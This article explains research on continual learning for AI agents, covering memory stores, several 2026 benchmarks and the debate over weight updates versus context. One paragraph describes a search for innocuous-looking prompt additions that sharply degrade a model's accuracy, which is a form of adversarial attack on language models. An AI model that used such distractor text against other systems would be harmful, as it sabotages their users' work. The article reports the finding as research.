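The agent could replace the note with "For current electronics prices, use the new column; prc holds prices from before the reorganisation." Deleting the old note would lose information the agent needs to answer questions about earlier prices. It would also leave dependent entries unchanged, such as a saved script that reads "prc" or a record of the most expensive camera. *PACMI* therefore stores memories as a network whose links show which memories depend on others. When new evidence invalidates one memory,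 the system follows the links to find others that may be wrong. It keeps the old versions as history.

Personal assistants have the same difficulty with saved facts about their users. In one example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they enjoy cycling to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a bicycle commute. The researchers wrote 400 such cases. For each one, they asked whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The best model they tested got 55.2% right. Models often found the new information but didn't act on it. The test covered models available by spring 2026 and several memory systems from research groups and companies.

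Reviewing notes between sessions might catch some of these errors before they affect a task. Letta calls this "sleep-time compute" and describes a background process that runs while the agent is idle, looking for contradictions, combining related notes and drawing general patterns from particular episodes. The company presents it as a promising direction but gives no measurements. The process could find that two notes about prices disagree, but it would have to query the database to learn which was right. If the agent had not yet encountered the new column, its notes would not contain a contradiction.

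### Why a larger store can make an agent worse

Adding more lessons to the context can lower performance even when each one looks relevant. In *ReasoningBank*, the agent succeeded at 49.7% of 187 shopping tasks with lessons from one earlier task, 46.0% with lessons from two and 44.4% with lessons from four. The drop from one to four is only ten tasks, and 44.4% is still above the 39.0% success rate without memory. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons conflict or distract the model.

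Irrelevant text in a prompt can, in extreme cases, greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. Remarks about honey and sleeping dolphins cut its accuracy on the AIME problems from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model returned a placeholder instead of an answer. A memory store is unlikely to produce such a damaging combination by chance, although a misplaced note could look much like one of these remarks.

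Retrieving more notes also makes it more likely that at least one is out of date. If 5% of the notes in a store are out of date and the errors are independent, an agent that retrieves one note has a 5% chance of reading an outdated one. If it retrieves ten, the chance of reading at least one outdated note is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The notes take time to read as well. Ten notes of 200 tokens add 2,000 tokens to the input for each action, or 80,000 over a task of 40 actions. A correct note can take more time to read than it saves, as with the utility problem in Soar and Prodigy. An operator could delete entries that the agent rarely uses, but this might remove a rule for preparing an annual report, which the agent needs only once a year.

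## Whether agents measurably improve with experience

A memory store is worth having only if the agent works better with it than without it. The agent's score on a job doesn't show this, because the score also reflects what the model could already do. Parth Asawa, who leads the work on Continual Learning Bench, illustrates the problem in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) with two imaginary models, GPT-6 and GPT-7, that learn equally well. GPT-7 is generally more capable, so it answers a series of database questions in fewer steps, and its higher total score makes it look like the better learner.

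A score that rises during a job is also weak evidence of learning, because the later problems may be easier. If they are harder, an agent that learns a great deal may still have a flat score.

### Gain as a share of what was left to learn

Gain avoids both difficulties, because it compares a system's score with its own score when the researchers reset it before each problem. To compare jobs that use different units, such as poker winnings and the accuracy of a sales forecast, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

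normalised gain = (experienced score − fresh score) / (maximum score − fresh score)

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1.0. It gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. An agent that went from 0.80 to 0.90 would gain only 0.10, but its normalised gain would be 50%. Education researchers had earlier used the same ratio to compare physics courses.

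Normalised gain depends on the chosen maximum, which may be impossible to reach. In the database job the maximum is 1.0, which an agent could earn only by answering all 40 questions without a single query. An agent that needed one query per question would score 0.93. If its fresh score was 0.40, its normalised gain would be 89%, although it had nothing more to learn.

### Six jobs with something to learn

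Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, has 301 problems in six jobs. Asawa and colleagues required each job to contain a hidden regularity that holds across problems, to give the agent a way to discover it, and to be hard enough that a new agent scores well below the maximum. They couldn't simply combine problems from existing tests, because those problems are unrelated and a capable model can do well on them without learning anything.

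| Job | Problems | What an agent can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering database questions | 40 | The layout of the tables and the meaning of the columns | A reorganisation after question 20 |
| Fixing bugs in Python software | 19 | Where the main code and the tests are | A different project after the first nine bugs |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels exist, including those now silent | More kinds of channel become active in each third |
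| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates for groups of products and cities | The agent sees a different shop each year |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival | Five studies, each with its own variables and codes |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times, and two come back |

The radio job shows most clearly how the comparison works. The agent has to report every occupied part of the band, but transmitters fall silent for long periods, so a single scan reveals only some of them. Its score is the overlap between the parts it reports and the parts actually occupied, divided by everything that either covers. When they started fresh, all 12 systems in the study averaged about 0.22 per scan, because they could not know about silent transmitters. Any higher score therefore came from experience.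 The best system, GPT-5.4 with its full history in context, averaged 0.51.

Two or three specialists reviewed each job for whether it was realistic, whether earlier problems helped with later ones, and whether any improvement would be large enough to measure. Each specialist spent an average of about two hours per round of review. Their approval shows that the jobs looked learnable to people who know the fields, but the benchmark has no human scores yet to show how much a person would learn.

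### Twelve systems and a best gain of 25.4%

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems, each pairing one of five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with a way of keeping experience. The simplest way was in-context learning, which leaves the whole history in the context window for as long as it fits. Other systems gave the model a notepad to update or used either Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, or ACE, which maintains a playbook. The 12 also included the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which compact their history. Every system except Codex went through each job five times, usually with the problems in a different order.

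Plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, 25.4%. The normalised gains below, for five of the systems, come from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each job. A negative figure means the system did worse with its experience than without it.

| Job | Plain context, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
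|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 71% | 65% | 75% | 42% | 13% |
| Database | 25% | 44% | 11% | 36% | 7% |
| Radio | 24% | 35% | 23% | 20% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 6% | 8% | 27% | 18% |
| Survival | 7% | −13% | 16% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −2% | 0% |
| Average | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Cost of all six jobs | $30.40 | $38.60 | $31.50 | $18.30 | $62.80 |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the winning system's average, which would be about 16% without it. The sales job suits an agent that keeps its records, because each year's export covers only one shop and the system that supplies it discards older exports. An agent that has seen three shops over several years can fit growth rates that it couldn't estimate from a single export. In poker, the winning system hardly gained, even against an opponent who called every bet.

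ACE, the most expensive system, gained about a third as much as the winner and cost twice as much. Both notepads that used the winner's model or GPT-5.4 gained less than plain context with the same model. Mem0 with GPT-5.4 was an exception, gaining as much as plain context did (20.2% against 20.1%) at the same cost. A more expensive model didn't guarantee more learning either. Claude Opus 4.7 with plain context gained 19.5% and cost $49.60.

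The order of the leading systems is uncertain. The 95% margins are 3.6 points for the winner, 5.7 for Claude Code and 5.9 for Mem0, so their ranges overlap. The researchers also ran the fresh comparison only once for each system and job, so luck in that run could shift a gain without widening its margin. A single job can also sway an average. GPT-5.4 with a notepad gained 7.8% on average, mainly because it lost 48% on the survival studies, and without them its average would be 19%. Asawa and colleagues' live leaderboard now gives this system 15.6%. The leaderboard also puts Claude Code level with plain context at 24.1%, and Mem0 ahead of plain context with GPT-5.4, at 22.4% against 18.9%. So the evidence against dedicated memory systems is strong for ACE but not for the whole group.

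Experience lowered the score in 16 of the 72 pairings of a system with a job, although many of these drops are small enough to be chance. All 16 were in poker, bug fixing and the survival studies. One of the largest drops was in poker. Over 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's standard forced bet) when it began each hand fresh, but nearly two-thirds less, 115, when it kept notes on its opponents in a notepad.

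Results with the same notepad also show why a gain needs to be read together with the score. In the survival studies, an agent scores above zero if its estimates are closer to the truth than giving every group of patients the study's average. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad rose from a total of −1.58 to −0.78, a normalised gain of 16%, but its estimates were still less accurate than the average.

### Carrying knowledge across a change

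Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts to find out when it arises. The stability part comes from the first problem after each change, when the agent can rely only on earlier experience. The plasticity part comes from the remaining problems, when the agent has had some feedback on the new conditions. They weight each part by its share of the problems, so the two add up to the normalised gain.

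Suppose a job has 20 problems in five blocks of four, and the fresh score is 0.40 on every problem. The agent averages 0.46 on the first problem of each block and 0.58 on the other three. Its overall average is 0.55, which gives the same 25% as before.

- Stability: 5/20 × (0.46 − 0.40)/0.60 = 2.5%
- Plasticity: 15/20 × (0.58 − 0.40)/0.60 = 22.5%

This agent learns quickly within a block but carries little of what it learned into the next. In the benchmark, plain context and Claude Code adapted fastest within a block. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted more slowly. ACE carried over almost nothing, as did GPT-5.4 with plain context.

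The stability figures are based on few observations. In the database job, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability by this definition, and at question 1 the agent has no experience to carry over. The split also measures something narrower than retention, because most of the jobs never return to earlier conditions. Poker does return to them, since the first opponent comes back for hands 51 to 60.

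Individual runs show how agents misuse experience. One agent scored 0.945 on its sales forecasts, then concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and submitted a flat forecast of about 230 a year. When its score slipped to 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand for the frame, and its next forecast rose 16% a year, from 321 to 580. It had several years of evidence about New York but reacted to the latest score each time.

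Another agent had the right evidence but didn't apply it. In its fifteenth set of survival data, 28 of the 36 groups of patients depended on variables that earlier studies had recorded but the current one had not. The agent decided that these groups belonged to another study and gave all 28 the same estimates, which earned it a score of 0.005.

In the database job, models often settled on a mistaken belief early and held on to it even though the grader kept marking their answers wrong. Asawa told Snorkel AI that the models struggled to reconsider what they knew even after learning that the database had changed. He expects developers to fix many such faults in context and memory systems during 2026.

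### What is known about the Claude Fable models

By late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, and none of them uses a Claude Fable model. Most of the evidence on Fable comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't include a gain that could go in the same table.

Soon after the benchmark appeared, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on it and found that it outperformed Opus and Sonnet models with the same memory system. In a conference talk describing the database job, *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), Lance Martin of Anthropic said that performance improved across the models he tested. He thinks stronger models are better at turning an episode into a rule that is useful later. AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*, a second-hand account of the experiment, describes the models' notes. Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded failures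 and unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 noted that prices might be in cents but often didn't check, and its "verification coverage", a measure of how much it had checked, ranged from 7% to 33%. Fable 5 reached 73% in its best run and wrote general rules that it could reuse.

Checked notes should be more useful, but this measures how an agent takes notes, not how much they help. Fable 5 could also score higher because it is more capable in general, an effect that gain was designed to remove. Anthropic's comparison using the card game Slay the Spire is closer to gain. Access to saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, which suggests that Fable 5 makes better use of its notes, at least in this game.

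Martin also gives an example of saved experience doing harm. A Claude model playing Pokémon saved a wrong note about its location and fell through a trapdoor. In five more attempts using its notes, it fell every time. After a separate process checked the notes against records of earlier play and corrected the location, the agent avoided the trap. Letta proposed this kind of review between sessions but gave no measurements. Martin calls the example anecdotal, though he reports that the process also helped in other evaluations.

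### A board game played over and over

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures learning by repetition. Its test, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The test covers the first five in-game days, which have 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

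Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The agents had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted. All three models stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert had achieved. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but they did so from the first playthrough.

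GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made mistakes that practice should correct. When an opponent or obstacle causes "fatigue" in this game, the player loses cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and lasts about 15 rounds, while a random player loses 3.5 and lasts about five. The two models lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the sources of fatigue.

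They also explored very little. A player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI counted 32 basic types of deck. Although most playthroughs didn't count towards their scores, each model used a single type for at least half of its playthroughs, and some used one type for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the scored ones, so it missed four chances to learn. When the researchers supplied a strategy guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-taking was not their only weakness.

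### How the result changed by October

Epoch AI revised the test several times, and these changes matter for reading its later results. At the end of July it introduced a measure of gain, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − best of two playthroughs in a run of only two

The learning score is an agent's better result from two at the end of a long run, minus its better result from two in a short run. If an agent completes 8 and 11 objectives at the end of the long run, and 7 and 6 in the short one, its learning score is 11 − 7, or 4. Taking the better of two results raises both numbers equally, so it doesn't produce a false gain. Agents in the short run have no practice games and know they must score as high as possible immediately. They can still take notes and use compaction, so the learning score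 measures the value of eight extra games, not of all experience.

In the July tests, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Five objectives out of a maximum of 21 is a substantial improvement, so the July result no longer holds for the best models. But Epoch AI doesn't say which setting produced the five. Since September it has also analysed its learning experiments internally instead of publishing the charts, so outsiders can't see whether the improvement was gradual or came from one discovery.

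The models seem to gain little from playing more than about ten games. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games but stopped in September because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect.

Fifteen people took part in a human baseline between mid-July and mid-August, and 13 finished. They played the same version of the game through a text interface, with up to ten playthroughs and 60 paid hours. They could earn a bonus for scoring 10 or more, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for 15 or more. The best human score is now 21. The researchers couldn't erase a person's memory to get a fresh score, so they compared each person's last two playthroughs with the first two. This may overstate human learning, because people knew their early games didn't count.

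GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. Epoch AI attributes its leap partly to one card that lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. The top human player had used the card too. Epoch AI banned the card from later tests, arguing that the benchmark should measure broad learning and not whether a model can find "one weird trick". Finding a shortcut through practice is also learning, and would be useful to an employer, so it is reasonable to object to the ban, but a single discovery can hide whether an agent has improved at anything else. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, and Astra's listed score now comes from a run without it.

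Epoch AI hired Generality Labs to audit the benchmark, and Generality Labs reviewed the original version in July. It praised the game's construction but concluded that the test made models look like worse learners than they might be. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. It recommended forcing agents to reorganise their notes, warning them before compaction, compacting at the end of a game, and using one compaction method for all models. Epoch AI agreed that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn, but it declined the changes because it wants to know how well models manage with little help, including whether they tidy their own notes. An operator who builds a better harness might therefore see larger gains than the benchmark shows.

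### Progress within a single long task

*EdgeBench*, released by ByteDance in July 2026, reports much more favourable results. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, while human experts needed an average of 57. An agent can run its own tests any number of times and can submit its work to a separate judge, which returns a score or comments.

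Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve for each of five models:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steep it is. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the agent scores 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four and 51 after twelve. Each doubling of the time adds less once the agent is past the halfway point.

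*EdgeBench* explains the curve's shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes others easier. If every achievement helped every other equally, progress would depend on both the share already achieved, x, and the share still missing, 1 − x. With time on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve, this gives dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x). The solution to this equation is the curve above.

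The formula accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average curve. When the researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the run to within a point. But it describes only averages. On single tasks, agents stalled for hours, made sudden breakthroughs or got worse. Other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for this formula, so the data don't establish that this formula, or the theory behind it, is the right one.

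The curve also cannot fall, because S(t) records the best result so far. An agent that ruined its program in the ninth hour would keep its score from the eighth. And a rising best score needn't involve learning, since repeated independent attempts would raise it too. To address this, *EdgeBench* compares continuous work with fresh restarts and reports that continuous work did better, so agents do benefit from their earlier work on the task. The benchmark doesn't test whether finishing one task helps with the next, which an employer would want from a lifelong learner.

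### Why the tests seem to disagree

In the same month, *EdgeBench* found steady progress by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI found none by the same two models. The most likely reason is that an agent improving a program can build on the better version even if it has forgotten how it got there, whereas a board game restarts each time and only the agent's notes and context can carry over. Agents in *EdgeBench* also get feedback from a judge on the quality of their work, while players in EBR-bench have to work out which objectives count. Sales forecasting, the job with the largest gains in Continual Learning Bench, has both advantages. The agent's files and programs stay in its workspace from year to year, and it gets a score after each forecast. Agents learned little in the survival studies, which provide no score.

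The tests also conflict on how much history to keep in view, and no window size suits every model and job. *EdgeBench* found that Opus 4.8 did better with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000. In EBR-bench, the same model scored 3.4 percentage points higher when the harness compacted its history at 250,000 tokens than when it did so only once the window was nearly full. Earlier compaction raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 points, or almost three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. In Continual Learning Bench, plain context did best.

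*EdgeBench* estimates that learning speed has doubled about every three months since September 2025. Its measure of speed also reflects general ability, since a stronger model makes better use of each hour even if it learns nothing from the last one. EBR-bench separates learning from general ability and found no improvement in learning in the year to July, then a clear gain over the next three months. Continual Learning Bench can't show a trend until someone runs newer models on it.

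Results also depend on who designs the test. ACE worked well in its developers' experiments, where the agent could see whether its code ran or crashed, but it ranked near the bottom of Continual Learning Bench. ACE gained nothing in the radio job, where a plausible report produces no error message.

For a firm whose agent keeps working on the same software, a decline may matter more than a slow gain. SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al., 2026) measures how coding agents degrade over long tasks as the requirements change. The best solve rate on Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard page is 32.1%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, followed by 31.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 29.6% for Opus 5.5. The work is clearly hard, and Astra's near-perfect ability to learn small games hasn't given it a lead here, but the solve rates don't show how much of the difficulty comes from an agent's own earlier code. In the bug-fixing job in Continual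 Learning Bench, each bug comes with a clean copy of the software, so the agent carries over only its experience. Even so, four of the 12 systems did worse with that experience than without it.

None of these tests resembles months of employment. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench is 120 hands of poker, and the longest EdgeBench runs lasted 72 hours on 18 tasks. Neither is long enough for an agent to encounter an annual report twice, or to lose a detail after dozens of context compactions.

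The three main tests also leave out agents that learn by changing their weights, though Asawa and colleagues hope that others will add such systems to their benchmark. Systems built by Fallah and colleagues and by Cursor have shown improvements, but each developer used its own test, so nobody can say whether weight updates would beat plain context at the same job and the same cost. A researcher could make the comparison by keeping a copy of the original weights and giving the same problems to both versions, as Asawa and colleagues do when they erase an agent's history. This would cost more than the existing tests because each of the five runs of a job would need its own training.

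## The dispute over whether current methods are enough

Nobody has compared weight updates with plain context on the same long job, so no experiment has settled what agents need. Researchers therefore argue partly from theory and partly from how fast AI has improved without lifelong learning.

### A world too big to learn once

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed base their case for constant learning on the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. They argue that an agent can only approximate such a world, so it has to keep updating its approximations.

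This can be true even when nothing in the world changes. Suppose a shop's weekly sales equal x², where x is the number of weeks since it opened, and an agent can only fit straight lines. In week 10, sales are 100 and rising by about 20 a week, so the agent's line predicts 300 for week 20, but the true figure is 400. If the agent fits a new line in week 19, when sales are 361 and rising by about 38 a week, it predicts 399. The rule behind the sales stayed the same, but the agent's model was too simple to represent it.

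A bigger agent would help here, since one that can fit curves needs to learn this rule only once. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a computation embedded in its world. An agent that is part of the world can't hold a complete copy of it, however large the agent is. But a bookkeeping agent doesn't need a complete copy, and we can't tell from the hypothesis alone how much the remaining error matters in a particular job.

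The hypothesis also doesn't establish that the updates should go into the model's weights. A note that sales are now rising by 38 a week would correct the forecast just as well as new weights would. To conclude that the weights must change, we also have to assume that notes and context can't hold enough corrections, or that the model can't use them well enough.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, an RL researcher who worked on AlphaGo, and Sutton give a different argument for learning from experience. They think developers are running out of human text good enough to improve a strong model, and that new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people have written. They also argue that any fixed method of generating artificial data will soon fall behind an improving agent, whereas the agent's own experience gets richer as it improves.

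Silver and Sutton also argue that human judgement limits what an agent can discover. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it may reject a good one that looks odd, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the eater's report a grounded reward because it measures what the action caused. They imagine a health assistant that follows its user for months and is rewarded based on a mix of the user's heart rate, sleep and activity. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would adjust the mix, so a little of it could guide a lot of learning.

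Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for learning from experience. But a proof checker allows unlimited safe attempts, so a developer can do this training before release, and the example doesn't show that an agent must keep learning afterwards. Silver and Sutton also don't require weight updates, since they define an RL algorithm in a footnote as one that learns by trial and error "by any means", including adaptation in context.

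Sutton has since made a stronger claim. In June 2026, he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). That autumn, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. This makes his claim hard to maintain in mathematics, but logic provides an unusually clear test there of whether an answer is right, and many jobs have no such test.

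Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded in Toronto in 2026, aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* compares those 20 watts to the power a human brain uses. The lab is named after OaK, a design Sutton presented the year before. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the summary of his talk, describes an agent in which every component keeps learning and each weight has its own learned step size. This could let a weight that represents a building's layout settle while one that tracks the weather keeps changing.

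The agent would also build its own abstractions. It might construct the feature "the door is open", set itself the task of making that true, learn a skill for doing so, learn to predict the skill's results, and then plan with those predictions. Sutton judged that parts of the design needed reliable methods of continual deep learning, which didn't yet exist. He now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, although the published experiments with that algorithm didn't measure forgetting.

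### What broad training and a long context might cover

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that agents need continual learning. In August 2025 he said there was some evidence that it would prove easier than it looks, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. *We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a summary of his February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, reports his view that what models learn in pre-training generalises so widely that, together with contexts of a million tokens, it already covers most of what people mean by learning on the job. In another interview that month, Amodei said he was sceptical that continual learning was needed but that nobody knew yet. He also suggested that leaving it out might be one way to make AI safe.

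Amodei's argument depends on two premises. One is that broad training leaves less to learn on the job. He says that RL on varied tasks now follows the same log-linear pattern as pre-training, in which each tenfold increase in computing brings roughly the same improvement. If that improvement carries over to unfamiliar jobs, a new model could start at the level an older one reached through experience. For example, an employer whose agent's score rose from 0.60 to 0.80 over a year would lose little by switching to a new model that scores 0.85 on its first day.

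The other premise is that context can supply whatever is specific to the job. Even a window that holds less than 1% of a year's records is enough if each task depends on a few facts that the agent can find. Context is less promising for skills learned from thousands of small cases, none of which matters much alone. Most people would expect a model trained only on very old books to have better scientific ideas if we also trained it on modern science than if we only put a long account of that science in its context. This is just an intuition, but defenders of long contexts have to address it.

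Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further than Amodei. He called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from what works, and predicted that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the more cautious claim that language models would transform society even if they never learned continually.

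Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer in early 2026 that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. He considered this very hard and said nobody had demonstrated it. The later ARC-AGI-3 results make working out the problem seem more achievable, at least in short games with clear rules.

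### Patel's video editor

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, argued the opposite in June 2025. He called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major obstacle to general intelligence, and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. He argued that a new employee may contribute little in the first month but becomes valuable after many corrections, while a model that can't accumulate corrections doesn't improve this way, however much it knows. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. The best counterexample is programming, which AI has largely taken over without continual learning, though programming is unusual because much of what an agent needs to know is already in the code and tests can show whether a change works.

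Patel's forecast changed sharply in November 2026. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence the better part of a decade away. As Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

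1. In two years, AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem. It did so largely through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields.
2. AI research rewards the same abilities. Laboratories mainly want to know whether a training recipe works, which they can measure, and they don't need a theory of why.
3. AI is already speeding up the work. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of AI.
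4. Once AI does the research itself, years of progress will fit into one.

None of these steps requires an agent to learn a job by doing it. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still thought that missing learning abilities made AI less productive. He wrote that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He hasn't withdrawn the 2025 argument, but he has changed his mind about how long the problem will last, because he expects automated researchers to solve it along with everything else.

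One reader objected that somebody first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This example may not help him much, because a laboratory could make rapid progress on such a measure without getting much closer to an agent that learns a job. GPT-6 Astra already learns the small games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person, but by Patel's account GPT-6 still can't edit his videos.

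In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, published a month before Patel's essay, Lambert (2026) questioned the last step. He expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a related doubt about whether AI progress would keep accelerating. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Faster research would have to work with a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that better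 AI could use those resources efficiently enough to sustain the acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away" once research speeds up, leaving AI that learns quickly from all sorts of experience.

The disagreement about data matters most for lifelong learning. A study that Patel helped fund compared training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That weakens the idea that progress has to wait for new data from the world. But the study concerned pre-training, and filtering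 can't reveal how a particular client reacts to a rough cut of a video. An agent may have to wait days to find out. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Silver and Sutton expect the time that real-world actions take to slow AI's improvement of itself.

### Learning by degrees

Some safety researchers think lifelong learning comes in degrees, and that instruction files and skill files are early forms of it. Large advances in AI may not need a breakthrough in learning. According to Anthropic figures reported by Patel, the share of the company's AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August, which fits this view. Anthropic released new models in that period, so the rise need not have come from agents learning through practice.

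The same researchers think some kinds of learning probably do require weight updates. Language models seem to handle many interrelated ideas in context poorly, which makes it hard to build one insight on another. People also turn deliberate steps into habits, as a cook does when learning to chop vegetables, and a model that has to reread its instructions every time can't do this. But it's often unclear what an agent should learn from a day's work, and training on all of it risks making the agent forget what it learned earlier. They therefore expect future agents to combine several methods.

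Google has published two designs that fall between fixed weights and full retraining. Titans (2024) adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning (2025) gives a model fast layers that respond at once and slow layers that preserve older knowledge. HOPE, the model Google built to test this second design, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. It outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Liu thought HOPE probably just forgot a little less, and Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted it would be enough.

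The weakness of this view is that it's hard to refute. If a saved note counts as a little lifelong learning, every agent qualifies, and no result could show that current methods have failed. The view becomes testable only when its supporters specify how much an agent must improve to do a job and which updates will fail to produce that improvement.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

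Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "learning". Transformer defines it as a model updating its weights, so an agent that relies on notes "can't actually learn from its mistakes". The same agent does learn by Silver and Sutton's definition. Both would predict that an agent with a note about cents will report the right price tomorrow, so no experiment on that agent could settle whether it learns. Sutton's remark that "all learning is continual" is also mostly about terminology, since he thinks the field invented a special name for something ordinary.

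The other disagreements are about facts, and future results could favour one side or the other.

| Question | Result that would favour more learning in the weights, or slower progress | Result that would favour current methods, or faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Can context and notes replace weight updates? | On one long job at equal cost, a copy that trains on its work pulls further ahead each month | The two copies stay level, or the gap closes with stronger models |
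| Does a bigger model make the world small enough? | Freezing a model hurts its work as much at each larger size | The harm from freezing shrinks as models grow |
| Is missing on-the-job learning the main limit on usefulness? | Agents keep failing at jobs like video editing until their gain from experience rises | Agents take over such jobs while their gain stays near zero |
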